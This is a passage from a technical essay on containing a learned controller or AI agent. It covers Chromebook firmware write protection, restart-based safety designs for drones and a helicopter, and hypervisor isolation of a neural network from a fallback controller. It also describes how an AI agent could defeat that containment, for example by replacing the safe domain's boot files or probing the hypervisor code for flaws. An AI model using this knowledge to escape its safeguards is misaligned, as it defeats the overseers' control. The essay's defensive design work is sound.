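The wiring around the pin has changed twice, according to MrChromebox.tech's *Firmware Write Protection on ChromeOS Devices* (a guide for people who replace their Chromebook's firmware, last updated in September 2026). Models from 2012 to 2016 have a screw, switch or jumper inside the case that connects the pin to ground. Most models from 2017 to 2022 have a Google security chip called Cr50, which drives the pin. On most early Cr50 models, the pin's state depends on whether the battery is connected, so unplugging the battery inside the case turns the protection off. Most families from 2023 onwards have a different chip, Ti50, and unplugging the battery no longer turns the protection off by itself.

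Google provided a way to turn the protection off because, according to the Chromium Projects, a buyer owns the whole laptop and should be free to install Linux, Windows or their own firmware. Google's engineers also need to correct firmware while they develop new models. The designers originally left physical attackers out of scope, reasonably arguing that anyone who can open the case and bypass the pin could also replace the chip.

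Unlike a screw, the Cr50 security chip can confirm that the person at the keyboard is the owner, but it also runs firmware that may have flaws. Milliron (2023) raised this concern on coreboot's mailing list. The reply was that a small bootloader, the chip's own start-up program, verifies the firmware at every reset and that the running firmware is then protected from modification. The bootloader is up to 16 kilobytes long and is not open source, and Milliron called it a bigger black box than was comfortable. The objection has some force, because outsiders have to trust Google about the code that now controls the pin, whereas they could inspect a screw themselves.

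The protection also depends on the chip's settings. The Chromium Projects' *Google Security Chip (GSC) Case Closed Debugging (CCD)* describes a factory setting that makes every function of the chip accessible and keeps write protection off until someone restores it. The chip normally requires a person to press the power button before it allows this access. But an owner who has unlocked the chip can waive that requirement for the future, and software on that laptop may then be able to gain the same access without anyone pressing the button.

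### What Ti50 checks, and what happens if a check fails

On older Chromebooks, a thief or a malicious repairer could disable the protection, replace the read-only firmware and close the case. The laptop would then start normally, because the intruder had replaced the code that should have detected the change. The Verified Boot designers acknowledged that this left the laptop completely exposed.

Ti50 deals with this by checking the read-only firmware from outside. At every start, before the main processor runs, it checks the read-only part of the firmware and the flash chip's protection registers, including the address range they cover. The register check detects the trick of clearing the registers and restoring the pin. A log that an owner posted in *Relationship between AllowUnverifiedRo and software write protect* shows Ti50 finding a wrong register value and rejecting the firmware in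 11 milliseconds.

The Chromium Projects' *Read-only firmware unlock on 2023+ devices* says that the check protects people who share a Chromebook or lose possession of one for a while. Owners can turn it off by entering developer mode (a setting for running modified software), giving a command as administrator, and pressing the power button whenever prompted over a period of up to five minutes. Unplugging the battery first shortens the wait. Even if a program could issue the command, a person would still have to press the button.

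The drawback is that if either check fails, Ti50 holds the main processor in reset. The laptop does not start, even in recovery mode from a USB stick, because the recovery firmware is part of what Ti50 failed to verify. According to coreboot's guide, a laptop is always recoverable while write protection is in place, but with Ti50 this is not true if the protected region itself has changed.

An owner at the keyboard can enter a sequence of key presses that suspends the check for 15 minutes, and can reinstall the official firmware during that time. If the altered firmware is too damaged to start, the owner needs an external programmer, a device that writes directly to the flash chip.

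Software alone should not be able to cause this lockout, because the pin prevents it from changing either thing that Ti50 checks. The more likely causes are an owner who replaces the firmware without turning off the check, or a mistake by the manufacturer. Google's *ti50_ap_ro_verification* describes a factory test that runs the check on each laptop's signed firmware, so that Ti50 does not disable laptops after they ship.

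Refusing to start is a sensible response to tampering for a laptop that holds someone's passwords, and it would be for a drone on the ground, where the company would lose only a delivery. But if the drone's computer reset in mid-air, failed the same check and refused to restart, the drone would fall. Its designers would have to apply the strict rule before takeoff and a more lenient one in flight.

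### Flaws that stay for the life of the device

Neither an intruder nor Google's update service can change the read-only firmware. The specification describes the start-up code as "unfixable" after release, so the designers wanted only the bare essentials in it. They left networking out of the recovery firmware, even though downloading a new system directly would be easier than finding a USB stick. Wireless networking would have needed far more code, all of which had to be correct when the laptop shipped, and users would have discovered a fault only when they needed it for a repair. The designers also planned to use an older signature format, because the newer one would have required a random-number generator in the read-only code.

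The root key is equally permanent. The specification called for an unusually long key, 8,192 bits, to last as long as the hardware, while the replaceable signing keys could be shorter and faster to check. Google planned to change the root key every four years, but only in new laptops. If the private half leaked, an intruder could sign firmware that every laptop already sold with that key would accept as genuine.

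According to coreboot, the protected region typically takes up a quarter of the flash chip on laptops with Intel-type processors. It has to contain everything needed to start the hardware from nothing, because recovery can't depend on any rewritable part. coreboot duplicates most of that code in the rewritable copies of the firmware, and the laptop uses their versions of the later start-up stages in ordinary operation. Google can therefore correct most faults with an update, and the protected versions of those stages run only in recovery.

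The same division could work for the delivery drone. The company could keep a plain landing routine in the protected region and a better, signature-checked one in rewritable memory. An update could fix a bug in the better routine, but fixing the plain one would mean sending a technician to every drone, so the plain routine should be as short and as thoroughly tested as possible.

Flash chips also offer stricter and looser locks. Winbond sells chips with a permanent lock, but warns that it rules out any later bug fix or security update, and gives the instructions only to customers who apply. For most users it recommends a lock that releases whenever the device loses power. A Chromebook's pin is somewhere between the two, because an owner can correct the firmware but has to be physically present to do it.

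In 2018 a flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1 processor showed a risk of fully permanent code. The X1, the main chip in the Nintendo Switch games console, runs its first program from a boot ROM inside the processor. The early Chromium design document had called this arrangement even more secure than a separate flash chip. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reports that the security researcher Kate Temkin found a coding mistake in that ROM that let someone run any program before the processor's protections took effect. Nvidia could make small corrections to the ROM in the factory but none afterwards, so every chip already sold would keep the flaw.

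The mistake was in the code for recovery mode, according to NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* (2018), an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws. A permanent error is awkward there because recovery code must accept outside data while little else on the device is running. Few people use recovery mode, so faults may also go unnoticed for years. An attacker needed physical access to the device's USB connection, which limited the damage and meant that an AI agent running on the device could not have used the flaw by itself.

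Other products contained the same chip, including several of Cisco's video-conferencing systems. Cisco (2018) couldn't correct the ROM either, so it released an update that permanently disabled the processor's recovery mode. Returning to older software does not restore the mode. The update protected secure boot, but nobody can now use recovery mode to repair those systems.

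## A helicopter controller restarted from read-only storage

A Chromebook checks its software only when it restarts, so an intruder can stay in control until the owner restarts it. A machine in flight needs to restart much sooner. In *Guaranteed Physical Security with Restart-Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2018) built a bench-top helicopter controller that restarts about once a second, whether or not anything seems wrong. Each restart loads clean software from read-only storage. A separate timer triggers the restarts, and software on the main computer cannot stop it.

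The design relies on inertia and does not try to detect attacks. Even an attacker who controls every motor needs time to move a machine from a safe state to a dangerous one, so the attacker cannot crash it if each restart comes early enough for clean software to recover the machine. *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a journal article by the same team, adds a variant with far fewer restarts.

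### What happens in each cycle

1. The timer sends a signal to the computer's reset pin. The computer stops whatever it is running and loads all its software again from read-only storage.
2. The network and debugging connections stay off. Only the sensors and motors are connected, and a simple safety controller steadies the machine.
3. Meanwhile, another program reads the sensors and calculates how long the machine would remain safe if an attacker took over. If the answer is too short, the safety controller keeps working until the machine is further from danger.
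4. That program tells the timer when to trigger the next restart.
5. The computer opens its outside connections, stops the safety controller and starts the mission controller, the complex program that does the useful work.

From then until the timer runs out, an intruder may replace both the mission controller and the operating system. *Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* (2017) gives an example in which an attacker takes over a drone after its second restart and flies it towards the edge of its safe zone. The timer runs out before the drone gets there, and the safety controller brings it back.

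The design takes its two controllers from the Simplex architecture but omits the switching logic that monitors the complex controller at every step. Abdi and colleagues object that most Simplex designs assume an attacker cannot corrupt that logic, an assumption that is hard to justify when the logic shares a computer with the software under attack. Moving the logic to a second board would solve the problem, but their design needs only one computer and a cheap timer.

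### A timer that accepts one setting

The restart timer runs on its own small microcontroller. An attacker could postpone the next restart by a year if the timer accepted new settings at any time. But if it never accepted any, the restarts would have to come at a fixed interval, short enough to keep the machine safe in the most dangerous state it might be in.

The timer accepts only one setting per cycle. Clean software makes that setting before the outside connections open, and the timer then switches off its own input until it has triggered the next restart, so an intruder who arrives later cannot change it. Forcing the main computer to restart early would not help the intruder either, because the timer keeps counting and its setting was calculated to allow for any motor commands in the meantime.

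A watchdog timer, the usual device for restarting a frozen computer, is weaker against an attacker. It resets the machine unless software services it in time, so hostile software can keep servicing it. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018), in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, use one in a related design whose mission controller may be a neural network. In every control cycle, a small program services the watchdog only if the safety controller and the switching logic have both run on time. That catches crashes and delays. But the researchers assume that a fault can silence these programs without altering their output, and an intruder with full rights could do both. (Some other devices have timers that only a signed message from a remote server can postpone.)

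### What the guarantee assumes

Abdi and colleagues assume that the stored software may contain bugs but is not malicious, and that it can be changed only with physical access while the machine is switched off. They also assume that the timer works, that the software stays clean after a restart while the outside connections are off, and that the attacker has no physical access. This is threat level 2 in the terms used earlier.

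Read-only storage matters as much as the timer. The prototype loads its software from a flash chip, and if an intruder could rewrite that chip, every later restart would load the intruder's version. The chip would need write protection like a Chromebook's.

The design also does not cover attacks on the sensors from outside, such as fake GPS signals or electromagnetic interference. It can tolerate an intruder who falsifies readings inside the computer, because the next restart removes the malicious software, but a restart cannot correct a sensor that is itself misled. Restarts would probably not have saved the two Amazon drones, since clean software would have received the same false lidar readings. This exclusion is common in the field. Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2022) make the same exclusion in *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint*,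 which covers at least ten designs for surviving attacks.

Abdi and colleagues assume an attacker who enters through a network, serial or debugging connection. A learned system may already be inside the machine, so turning off the connections does not keep it out. The design can still contain the learned system if no part of that system runs before the timer is set. The mission controller starts last, so a badly behaved neural network in the stored image would be unused data while the safety controller ran. That would not hold if the safety controller needed the network, for example to interpret camera images.

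The company could apply this design to the delivery drone's flight controller alone. The AI agent's computer would then be one of the outside connections, and the flight controller would ignore it after each restart until the timer was set.

### Admissible and recoverable states

The calculation in step 3 uses two sets of states, where a state is a list of the machine's positions, angles and speeds.

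- S, the admissible states, contains every state that breaks none of the machine's safety limits. For a drone, this could be every state in which it is above the ground.
- R, the recoverable states, is a part of S. If the safety controller takes over in R, the machine never leaves S.

A drone that is falling too fast to stop before it hits the ground is still in S but no longer in R.

The limits of the machine determine S, while R depends on how good the safety controller is. Abdi and colleagues use a method that engineers have also applied to automated landing manoeuvres for the F-16. It approximates the machine's motion with linear equations and finds a safety controller together with a formula

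V(x) = xᵀPx

where x is the state, measured from a resting point, and P is a table of fixed numbers. V is zero at the resting point and grows with distance from it. The method chooses P so that V always falls while the safety controller is in charge, and so that every state with V below 1 is within the safety limits and the motors' abilities. R is then the set of states with V below 1. A machine that starts at V = 0.8 can never reach 1, so it stays safe indefinitely.

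A safe window is a length of time λ for which the machine can tolerate an attacker. Starting from the current state, λ has to meet three conditions:

1. Whatever commands the motors receive, the machine stays in S for the whole of λ.
2. If the safety controller takes over at the end of λ, the machine still stays in S.
3. Within a fixed time α after taking over, the safety controller brings the machine into R.

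The restart itself has to fit inside the window. As Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, explain, the motors keep following the last command they received while the computer restarts, and an attacker may have sent it. The timer must therefore go off at

λ − restart time − time already spent calculating

after the sensor reading on which the program based λ, less the calculation time because the timer starts counting only when the calculation is finished.

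### A drone at 20 metres

An idealised drone makes the calculation easier to follow. It hovers at 20 metres and moves only up and down. An adversary can accelerate it downwards at 10 m/s², about the same as switching off its motors, and the safety controller can brake at 10 m/s². Suppose the adversary is in control for λ seconds:

- distance fallen = ½ × 10 × λ² = 5λ²
- speed at the end = 10λ
- distance needed to stop = (10λ)² ÷ (2 × 10) = 5λ²

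The drone has to fall and stop within 20 metres, so 10λ² ≤ 20, and the longest window λ is √2 seconds, or about 1.41 seconds. If the computer takes 0.39 seconds to restart, as the helicopter's does, the restart must begin within about 1.02 seconds.

Without braking, the drone would hit the ground in 2 seconds. If a designer scheduled the safety controller to take over at 1.9 seconds, the drone would by then be falling at 19 metres per second, 2 metres above the ground.

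The window also depends on the drone's height and speed when the calculation runs:

| Starting state | Safe window | Latest start of a 0.39 s restart |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering at 20 m | 1.41 s | 1.02 s |
| At 20 m, descending at 5 m/s | 0.96 s | 0.57 s |
| Hovering at 5 m | 0.71 s | 0.32 s |
| Hovering at 1 m | 0.32 s | None |

Below about 1.5 metres, the window is shorter than the time a restart takes, so the safety controller would have to climb before handing over to the mission controller, and the mission controller could never land the drone. A real drone would also need wider margins, because an adversary could flip it over and the safety controller would have to right it before braking.

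### Finding the longest window

The real helicopter has no such simple formula, so Abdi and colleagues test one candidate window at a time. For each candidate, the program calculates a box containing every state the helicopter could reach if the motors received any commands within their range. The box has one dimension for each position, angle or speed, and the program moves each face outwards at the greatest possible rate. The box usually includes some unreachable states too, so any error makes the window shorter than it needs to be. On small processors, this method can give useful results in as little as 5 milliseconds.

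A binary search chooses the candidates. If one passes, it becomes the lower limit and twice its length becomes the upper limit. If it fails, it becomes the upper limit. The next candidate is halfway between the two limits.

For the drone at 20 metres, suppose the lower limit starts at the restart time and the first guess is 1 second. That guess passes. The search then tries 1.5 seconds (fails), 1.25 (passes), 1.88 (fails), 1.56 (fails) and 1.41 (passes). After these six tests, it is within a hundredth of a second of the true answer.

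The search stops after 50 milliseconds even if a longer window might exist. If it hasn't found one long enough for a restart, the safety controller stays in charge and the search begins again with fresh sensor readings. An attacker who pushes the machine close to danger therefore keeps the safety controller in charge for longer after the next restart.

### Tests on the helicopter and a simulated warehouse

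The helicopter has two fans. It can rise, tilt and travel round its base, and it must not hit the table. Its controller ran on one core of a ZedBoard, a development board with a 667 MHz processor. The controller used FreeRTOS, a small operating system for tasks with strict deadlines. The safety controller sent commands every 20 milliseconds, and a full restart took at most 390 milliseconds.

The same board also controlled the heating and cooling of a warehouse simulated on a PC, with the goal of keeping the room between 20 and 30°C. The longest safe window was 1.23 seconds for the helicopter and 6,235 seconds, or about an hour and three-quarters, for the warehouse.

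Abdi and colleagues ran four attacks:

- In the warehouse, with 45°C outside and 25°C in the room, the attacker turned both heaters to full power as soon as the secure period ended. The computer restarted before the room reached 30°C, and the safety controller cooled it.
- On the helicopter, the attacker killed the mission controller at a random moment.
- The attacker fed the mission controller false sensor readings throughout the time it was in charge.
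- The attacker switched off the fans immediately after every secure period.

The helicopter never hit the table. In the last attack, it lost height in every cycle until the safety controller took over and raised it again. It made no progress along its route because it spent nearly all its time restarting or recovering.

The researchers started these attacks themselves and did not try to break into the computer, stop the timer or rewrite the stored software. The results are good evidence for the timing calculation and the safety controller, but not for the protections that the calculation depends on. A Linux PC passed sensor readings and motor voltages between the board and the helicopter. The timer did not restart that PC, so an intruder who controlled it could have bypassed the whole design. A product would need a direct connection or an equally well-protected relay.

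### The cost of restarting

The mission controller does no work during a restart or while the safety controller is in charge. The helicopter's longest window is 1.23 seconds, and a 390-millisecond restart and one 50-millisecond search leave the mission controller 0.79 seconds of it, or 64% of the cycle. Abdi and colleagues put the average at 51.2% across all the states in which the mission controller could run at all. For the warehouse, the figure was 99.9%.

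A restart also erases the computer's memory, so the safety controller has to work from current readings alone. Filters that smooth out sensor noise lose their past readings, and a connection to a remote server may take longer to set up than the time between restarts. A mission controller that depends on its memory, such as an AI agent following a long plan, is a poor fit for this version.

Nobody can update the stored software remotely, as with a Chromebook's read-only firmware. A company that often retrains its neural network could keep the network in ordinary storage and load it after setting the timer. The guarantee would still hold, because it already covers the worst the mission controller could do, but a restart would no longer remove a corrupted network.

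### Using TrustZone instead of restarts

The journal article's variant avoids most restarts by using ARM TrustZone, a feature of some ARM processors that divides the hardware into a secure side and an ordinary side. Programs on the ordinary side cannot read or change the secure side's memory, though secure programs can read the ordinary side's. Abdi and colleagues combined TrustZone with LTZVisor, a hypervisor (a thin layer of software that divides one computer among several isolated systems).

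The safety controller and the window calculation run on the secure side, and everything else runs on the ordinary side. Before the secure side pauses, it sets its own wake-up time, so no external timer is needed. When that time comes, the hypervisor immediately suspends the ordinary side, whatever it is doing.

Switching sides with TrustZone takes less than 12 microseconds, compared with 390 milliseconds for a restart. With restarts, the mission controller could not run in any state whose safe window was shorter than 390 milliseconds. TrustZone let it run in most of those states and enlarged the helicopter's manoeuvring region by 234%. On average, the mission controller ran 85.1% of the time, up from 51.2%. Most of the remaining time went to calculating safe windows and moving away from danger. The warehouse saw no noticeable improvement, because 390 milliseconds was already negligible there.

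The main drawback is that compromised software persists. The attacker still cannot crash the helicopter but can indefinitely keep it from doing its job. The researchers therefore added occasional full restarts, which the secure side can trigger at random or when it detects something suspicious. Before each restart, the secure side lets the safety controller move the helicopter to a state where it can survive the restart.

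In the prototype, each secure period had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a restart. In the test where the attacker killed the mission controller, each cycle had a 1 in 100 chance of an attack. At those rates, the mission controller would work for about 100 cycles on average and then stay down for about 1,000. Random restarts alone would make this helicopter safe but nearly useless under repeated attack, so detection matters more than in the original design.

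The variant also requires more trust, because TrustZone and the hypervisor share a chip with the attacker's software and must always control its memory, interrupts and devices correctly. The external timer has one input, which is off whenever an attacker could reach it. The researchers assume that nobody can compromise the secure side. That is reasonable for many intruders, but a level 3 system looking for flaws would have more to search. Processors with TrustZone also cost more than the simplest microcontrollers, and Abdi and colleagues recommend ordinary restarts for slow systems like the warehouse.

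### Fixed schedules and crashes as triggers

Other designs skip the window calculation. *YOLO* (Arroyo, Ibn Ziad and colleagues, 2019) describes resetting a real quadcopter running PX4 at regular intervals. A full reboot took about 1.5 seconds, and the drone crashed very often. The team then saved a copy of the working memory just after start-up in a locked region of flash memory. Restoring that copy at each reset took about 3 milliseconds. The drone flew about as steadily as usual with resets a second or more apart, but oscillated when they came more often. A car's engine controller tolerated a reset every 125 milliseconds.

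These tests show how many resets a machine can tolerate, but not how long it can tolerate an attacker controlling it. With a reset every second, an intruder could control the motors for almost a second at a time. The idealised drone would have to hover at 10 metres or higher to survive that.

Restarting at fixed intervals can make damage more likely, because small chances add up over many attempts, as they did with Wan and colleagues' gate. Abdi and colleagues describe a hypothetical machine on which attacks tend to succeed about 30 or about 350 seconds after start-up. Restarting every 20 seconds prevents the late attacks but gives the attacker a new chance at an early one each time, so for part of the machine's operation the total risk is higher than with no restarts. A correctly calculated window avoids this because no attempt can succeed as long as the assumptions hold.

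Restarting does not fix the flaw that let the attacker in, so the same attack may work again in the next cycle. Both teams therefore change something at random on each restart, such as the order in which programs start or the values that guard parts of memory. This slows an attacker who relies on knowing the memory layout. It would do little against a neural network that sends bad commands through its normal output.

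A system can also restart its controller only when the controller's software crashes. *Verifying Safety for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems via Reactive Software Restart*, by Niu, Sahabandu and colleagues, considers this approach for crashes caused by an intruder's faulty input. Such restarts are rarer but come at unpredictable times, and the safety proof needs a limit on how long a compromised controller can run before it crashes. A learned controller that flies badly while its software keeps running would never trigger a restart.

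### Machines that move faster

Small drones leave very little time for a restart. In *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control*, Romagnoli, Krogh and colleagues (2018) simulated a quadcopter that had to stay within 1 metre horizontally and 2.5 metres vertically of its target point. They calculated that it could tolerate at most 0.18 seconds of attack and restart combined, with the restart taking 0.03 seconds.

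They got that much only by limiting what an attacker could do. A trusted hypervisor checked the motor commands and cut the available roll and pitch torque by a factor of 200, from 0.66 to 0.0033 newton-metres. The safety controller kept the full range. The same limits apply to the mission controller even without an attack, so it can turn the drone only gently. The researchers also left wind and errors in the mathematical model for later work, although either could make the true window shorter than the calculated one.

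Romagnoli, Krogh and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime System Support for CPS Software Rejuvenation*, applied the approach to PX4, again in simulation. Restoring the software took about 15 milliseconds, but recovering an accurate position estimate took much longer. PX4 estimates position and speed by combining sensor readings over time, and each restore brought back an old estimate. The safety controller therefore flew the drone for at least 3 seconds after each restore while the estimate improved. The mission controller then flew it for 0.3 seconds, about 9% of the cycle. The drone completed a square course under attack, but even without attacks it was slower and less accurate than a drone that never restored its software.

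The PX4 autopilot normally flies the drone home and lands it when the data link drops. This design cuts the link in every cycle, so the researchers also had to change that safety rule to keep the drone flying while disconnected.

*A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) proves that a group of connected machines can survive repeated attacks if the whole group has time to return to its starting region before the next attack begins. A single machine like Abdi and colleagues' can get that time by keeping its connections off.

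To keep the position estimate from becoming too old, the PX4 design saves a new copy of the running software in every cycle, just before the mission controller starts. It saves with the network off and blocks the save command while the drone is open to attack. But the copy is no longer read-only, so if corrupted software got into it, each later restore would bring the corruption back.

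## A neural network and a safety controller on one chip

In Abdi and colleagues' design, an intruder can drive the helicopter's motors until the next restart, but Nesti and colleagues never connect the learned system to the motors. Their neural network runs on the same chip as the fallback layer, and a hypervisor keeps the two apart. The network can only send proposals to the fallback's side, which checks them and drives the motors. The fallback's simple controller is already running, so it can take over within one control cycle, without a restart.

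The chip, an AMD Zynq UltraScale+, has four main processor cores. The CLARE hypervisor runs directly on the hardware and creates two domains, each with its own operating system. The rich domain runs Linux and the neural network. The safe domain runs the safety monitor and the simple controller, and only it can access the motors and the sensors that the monitor uses. Three of the researchers also work for Accelerat, which develops CLARE.

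### How the hypervisor divides the chip

On the first test machine, a pendulum, the rich domain had three cores and 2 gigabytes of memory, and the safe domain had one core and 256 megabytes. Martins and Pinto (2023), in *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems*, explain how such a division works. Whenever a program uses a memory address, the processor translates it twice, and only the hypervisor controls the second translation. That translation has no entry for the other domain's memory, so any attempt to access it fails. Administrator rights inside Linux don't change this, so the arrangement can stop level 2 software.

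A network card or an accelerator can copy data into memory without involving a processor core, so a hostile domain could use its device to overwrite the other domain's memory. A separate unit, the IOMMU, guards against this by translating and checking the addresses that devices use.

The domains exchange messages through small shared-memory buffers. The second test machine, a rover, has two, and each domain can write to one and only read the other. A 64-byte message made the round trip in 10 microseconds or less in over 99% of 10,000 trials. The pendulum's monitor also checks that the network's latest proposal is recent, so a frozen or late network triggers the simple controller, just as a dangerous state does.

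### Delays through shared hardware

Two domains that cannot access each other's data can still slow each other down, because they share main memory and the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. Martins and Pinto tested four other hypervisors on a chip from the same family. When one guest system wrote to memory continuously, programs in another could take twice as long or slightly more. A common way of partitioning the cache cut the worst slowdown to about 60%, but it slowed programs by up to 20% even when nothing else was running.

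CLARE partitions the cache and reserves memory bandwidth. *LMS-AR* (2026) describes the usual method, in which each core gets a budget of memory traffic per period. Hardware counters track its use, and a core that exceeds its budget waits for the next period. For example, if the learned system's cores use up their budget for a one-millisecond period in 0.3 milliseconds, they stop for the other 0.7.

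The reservation matters because partitioning the cache does not stop a deliberate attack. In *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, Bechtel and Yun (2019) slowed a program running on its own core more than 300-fold by overloading a buffer inside the cache, whether or not the cache was partitioned. The main steps of the pendulum's safety code take at most about 13 microseconds per cycle. Slowed 300-fold, they would take up to 3.8 milliseconds, nearly the whole 4-millisecond control cycle. Bechtel and Yun stopped their attack with an extended form of bandwidth limiting.

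Even the IOMMU can cause delays. Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025) found in *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* that small transfers could take up to 1.79 times as long when devices competed for the IOMMU's cache of recent address translations. Most machines can tolerate that if the designer has allowed for it. Nesti and colleagues report no test in which the rich domain tried to overload the memory, so their timings are evidence only about ordinary operation.

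### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

The pendulum is a rod that a motorised arm has to keep upright. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculates xᵀPx, the same kind of formula that defined the helicopter's recoverable states. If the result reaches 1, the simple controller takes over. The network gets control back only when the result falls below 0.1, so that the two controllers don't keep alternating. When the researchers gave the rod a strong push, the network's response drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the rod, and the network then resumed control.

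The rover drove itself along a corridor using a lidar and a camera. Only the lidar's distance readings reach the safe domain's monitor, because they are more reliable than distances estimated from images. As the rover gets closer to an obstacle, the simple controller caps its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and then stops it until a person allows it to continue. The researchers first drove the rover at a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 metres per second to check that the controller stepped in early enough for it to brake. They then threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds.

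A simulated attacker doubled the neural network's speed commands over the internet. The rover weaved more than usual, and the simple controller repeatedly limited its speed, but the rover finished the course without an emergency stop. The researchers concede that this might not count as a proper cyber-attack. The doubled commands went through the ordinary message buffer, so the test provides some evidence that the speed limits work, but little evidence about whether an intruder could break out of the rich domain.

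The rover's safe domain is also more complex than the pendulum's. The pendulum uses a small real-time operating system, while the rover uses a stripped-down Ubuntu Linux and ready-made robotics software that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. These choices made it easier to connect the lidar and the motors, but nobody could verify that much code as the Simplex architecture requires for a fallback.

### What the separation rests on

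Every guarantee so far depends on the hypervisor's code. Martins and Pinto counted about 8,400 lines in Bao, a hypervisor designed for this purpose, and 67,000 in a reduced version of Xen, a more general one. A third hypervisor, seL4, has mathematical proofs of important properties, but at the time of the comparison those proofs did not cover its use on several cores at once. A level 3 system would look for errors in this code first, so a short hypervisor has a considerable advantage even if it has fewer features.

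The configuration matters as much. It lists which cores, memory and devices each domain gets, and the hypervisor enforces it even if it is wrong. On the rover, the motors are on one USB port and the camera is on another. If an engineer swapped the two entries, the neural network's domain would control the motors directly, even though no software had failed.

Salamini, Alonso Salazar and colleagues point out in *A Design Flow to Securely Isolate FPGA Bus Transactions in Heterogeneous SoCs* that circuits in the chip's programmable logic, which can speed up neural networks, may be able to mark their own memory requests as coming from a trusted source. Any component that can issue memory requests can usually also reach the IOMMU's settings. The researchers add circuits that keep the markings on memory requests fixed, and start-up firmware that sets up the IOMMU and then locks its settings.

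All of this protects memory while the machine is running. The hypervisor, its configuration and the safe domain's software are also stored as files, which the chip loads at each start. On the boards that Martins and Pinto used, a start-up program called U-Boot loads the hypervisor and, in most cases, both guest systems. If those files are on a memory card that Linux in the rich domain can write to, an agent in that domain could replace the safe domain's software with a version that has no landing controller. The hypervisor would still keep the two domains separate, but at the next restart the chip would load the altered software and the hypervisor would protect that version.

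Jailhouse, another of the four hypervisors, has a more direct form of this problem. *Look Mum, no VM Exits! (Almost)* (2017) describes how an ordinary Linux system starts first, then loads Jailhouse and gives up part of the machine to it. Anyone who controls that Linux system before it loads Jailhouse also controls Jailhouse and everything started after it.

The rover's board is from AMD's Kria range of starter kits. According to the *Boot Firmware Overview* from Xilinx, now part of AMD, the factory locks most of the kits' start-up flash memory but leaves two copies of the start-up firmware, A and B, writable. Xilinx's *Kria SOM Boot Firmware Update* describes a Linux command that updates them one at a time. According to Xilinx's *Boot Image Recovery Tool*, a recovery tool starts if both copies fail or someone holds down a button at power-on. This protects well against a failed update, but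 on its own it doesn't stop hostile software that can use the same command.

The modules Xilinx sells for finished products come with this flash memory empty and unlocked, so a company that tests its rover on a starter kit and then switches to these modules has to add the locks itself. The company also has to check signatures at each stage of start-up, as a Chromebook does, including those of the hypervisor, its configuration and the safe domain's software. Salamini and colleagues assume that nobody can defeat secure boot. Nesti and colleagues say CLARE can shut down a misbehaving domain and restore it from a trusted backup, but that backup needs the same protection.

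Sharing a chip can also slow start-up. In Martins and Pinto's tests, a small real-time system under Bao started in 1.7 seconds alone and in 5.7 seconds alongside Linux, mostly because U-Boot also had to load the much larger Linux files. If a drone's chip reset in mid-air, the drone would have to wait for its landing controller while the learned system's software loaded.

### A safety core or a separate board

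Some chips, including many for vehicles, have an extra processor core for safety functions. The Zynq has two real-time cores of this kind in addition to its four main cores, although Nesti and colleagues ran the pendulum's fallback on a main core. In the system that Salamini and colleagues consider, the real-time processor runs its own operating system, and hardware protection units reserve memory and devices for it. The hypervisor then doesn't have to divide the main cores' time and memory between the neural network and the fallback. But a flaw in the hypervisor could still affect the fallback if software on the main cores can reprogram the protection units or reset the safety core.

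A safety core usually shares the chip's power supply, and often its clock and main memory. If the supply fails, the network and its fallback stop together. Software may also be able to cause such a failure. Martins and Pinto explain that the controls for different devices' clocks, resets and power are often so close together in memory that a hypervisor cannot give a domain one without the others. If the neural network's domain is given control of its camera's clock, it may also be able to stop the clock of the port that drives the motors. The hypervisor can instead make such changes on the domain's behalf, but this adds code that must be trusted.

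A separate board can have its own memory, clock and power supply. *Look Mum, no VM Exits! (Almost)* reports that makers of safety-critical products still tended to use separate hardware in 2017, even though multi-core chips were widespread. The objections to separate hardware are its cost, weight and power use. Xilinx (2019), a chip vendor, argues that dedicating one core to trusted software and another to untrusted software saves money and board space. It concedes that the two cores must then share memory and network connections unless the designer pays for separate ones.

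Messages between boards can also take longer. The serial line that carries the pendulum's telemetry would need about 5.6 milliseconds to send 64 bytes one way, which is longer than a control cycle. Faster links are available, and the delay would matter little for a rover that makes ten decisions a second.

The delivery drone already has two boards because its AI agent runs on a separate computer. Moving the landing controller onto the agent's chip would save some weight but give up a separation the company has already paid for. It would be better to keep the flight controller separate and restrict the link so that the flight controller accepts destinations from the agent but not new settings, firmware updates or motor commands. The flight controller should also have enough reserve power to land if the agent's computer drains or short-circuits the main supply.

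### Called too late

A landing controller is useless if the monitor switches to it after the drone has left its recoverable states, even if the controller runs on a separate board with perfect write protection. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calls it a common error to assume that the fallback can recover from any state within the safety limits.

Checking also uses up time. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), which is about mobile networks, gives the condition as

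decision time + checking time + enforcement time ≤ time allowed for one control cycle

A more thorough check may therefore make a machine less safe if it no longer fits in the time available. On the pendulum, the slowest complete cycle, including the neural network's calculation, took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available. Nesti and colleagues' analysis recommends that the monitor predict where the next command will take the rod, but to save time they had it check only where the rod is now. In principle, one bad command could push the rod past recovery before the next check. They say this never happened in extensive experiments, probably because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious.

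Old readings cause the same problem. The rover's lidar takes ten scans a second, and at 3 metres per second the rover travels 30 centimetres between scans. Al-Eryani simulated a monitor that estimated a network's load from several past measurements but did not bring the estimate up to date. The network left its safe range at step 16, but the monitor did not trigger the fallback until step 18.

### Too little authority

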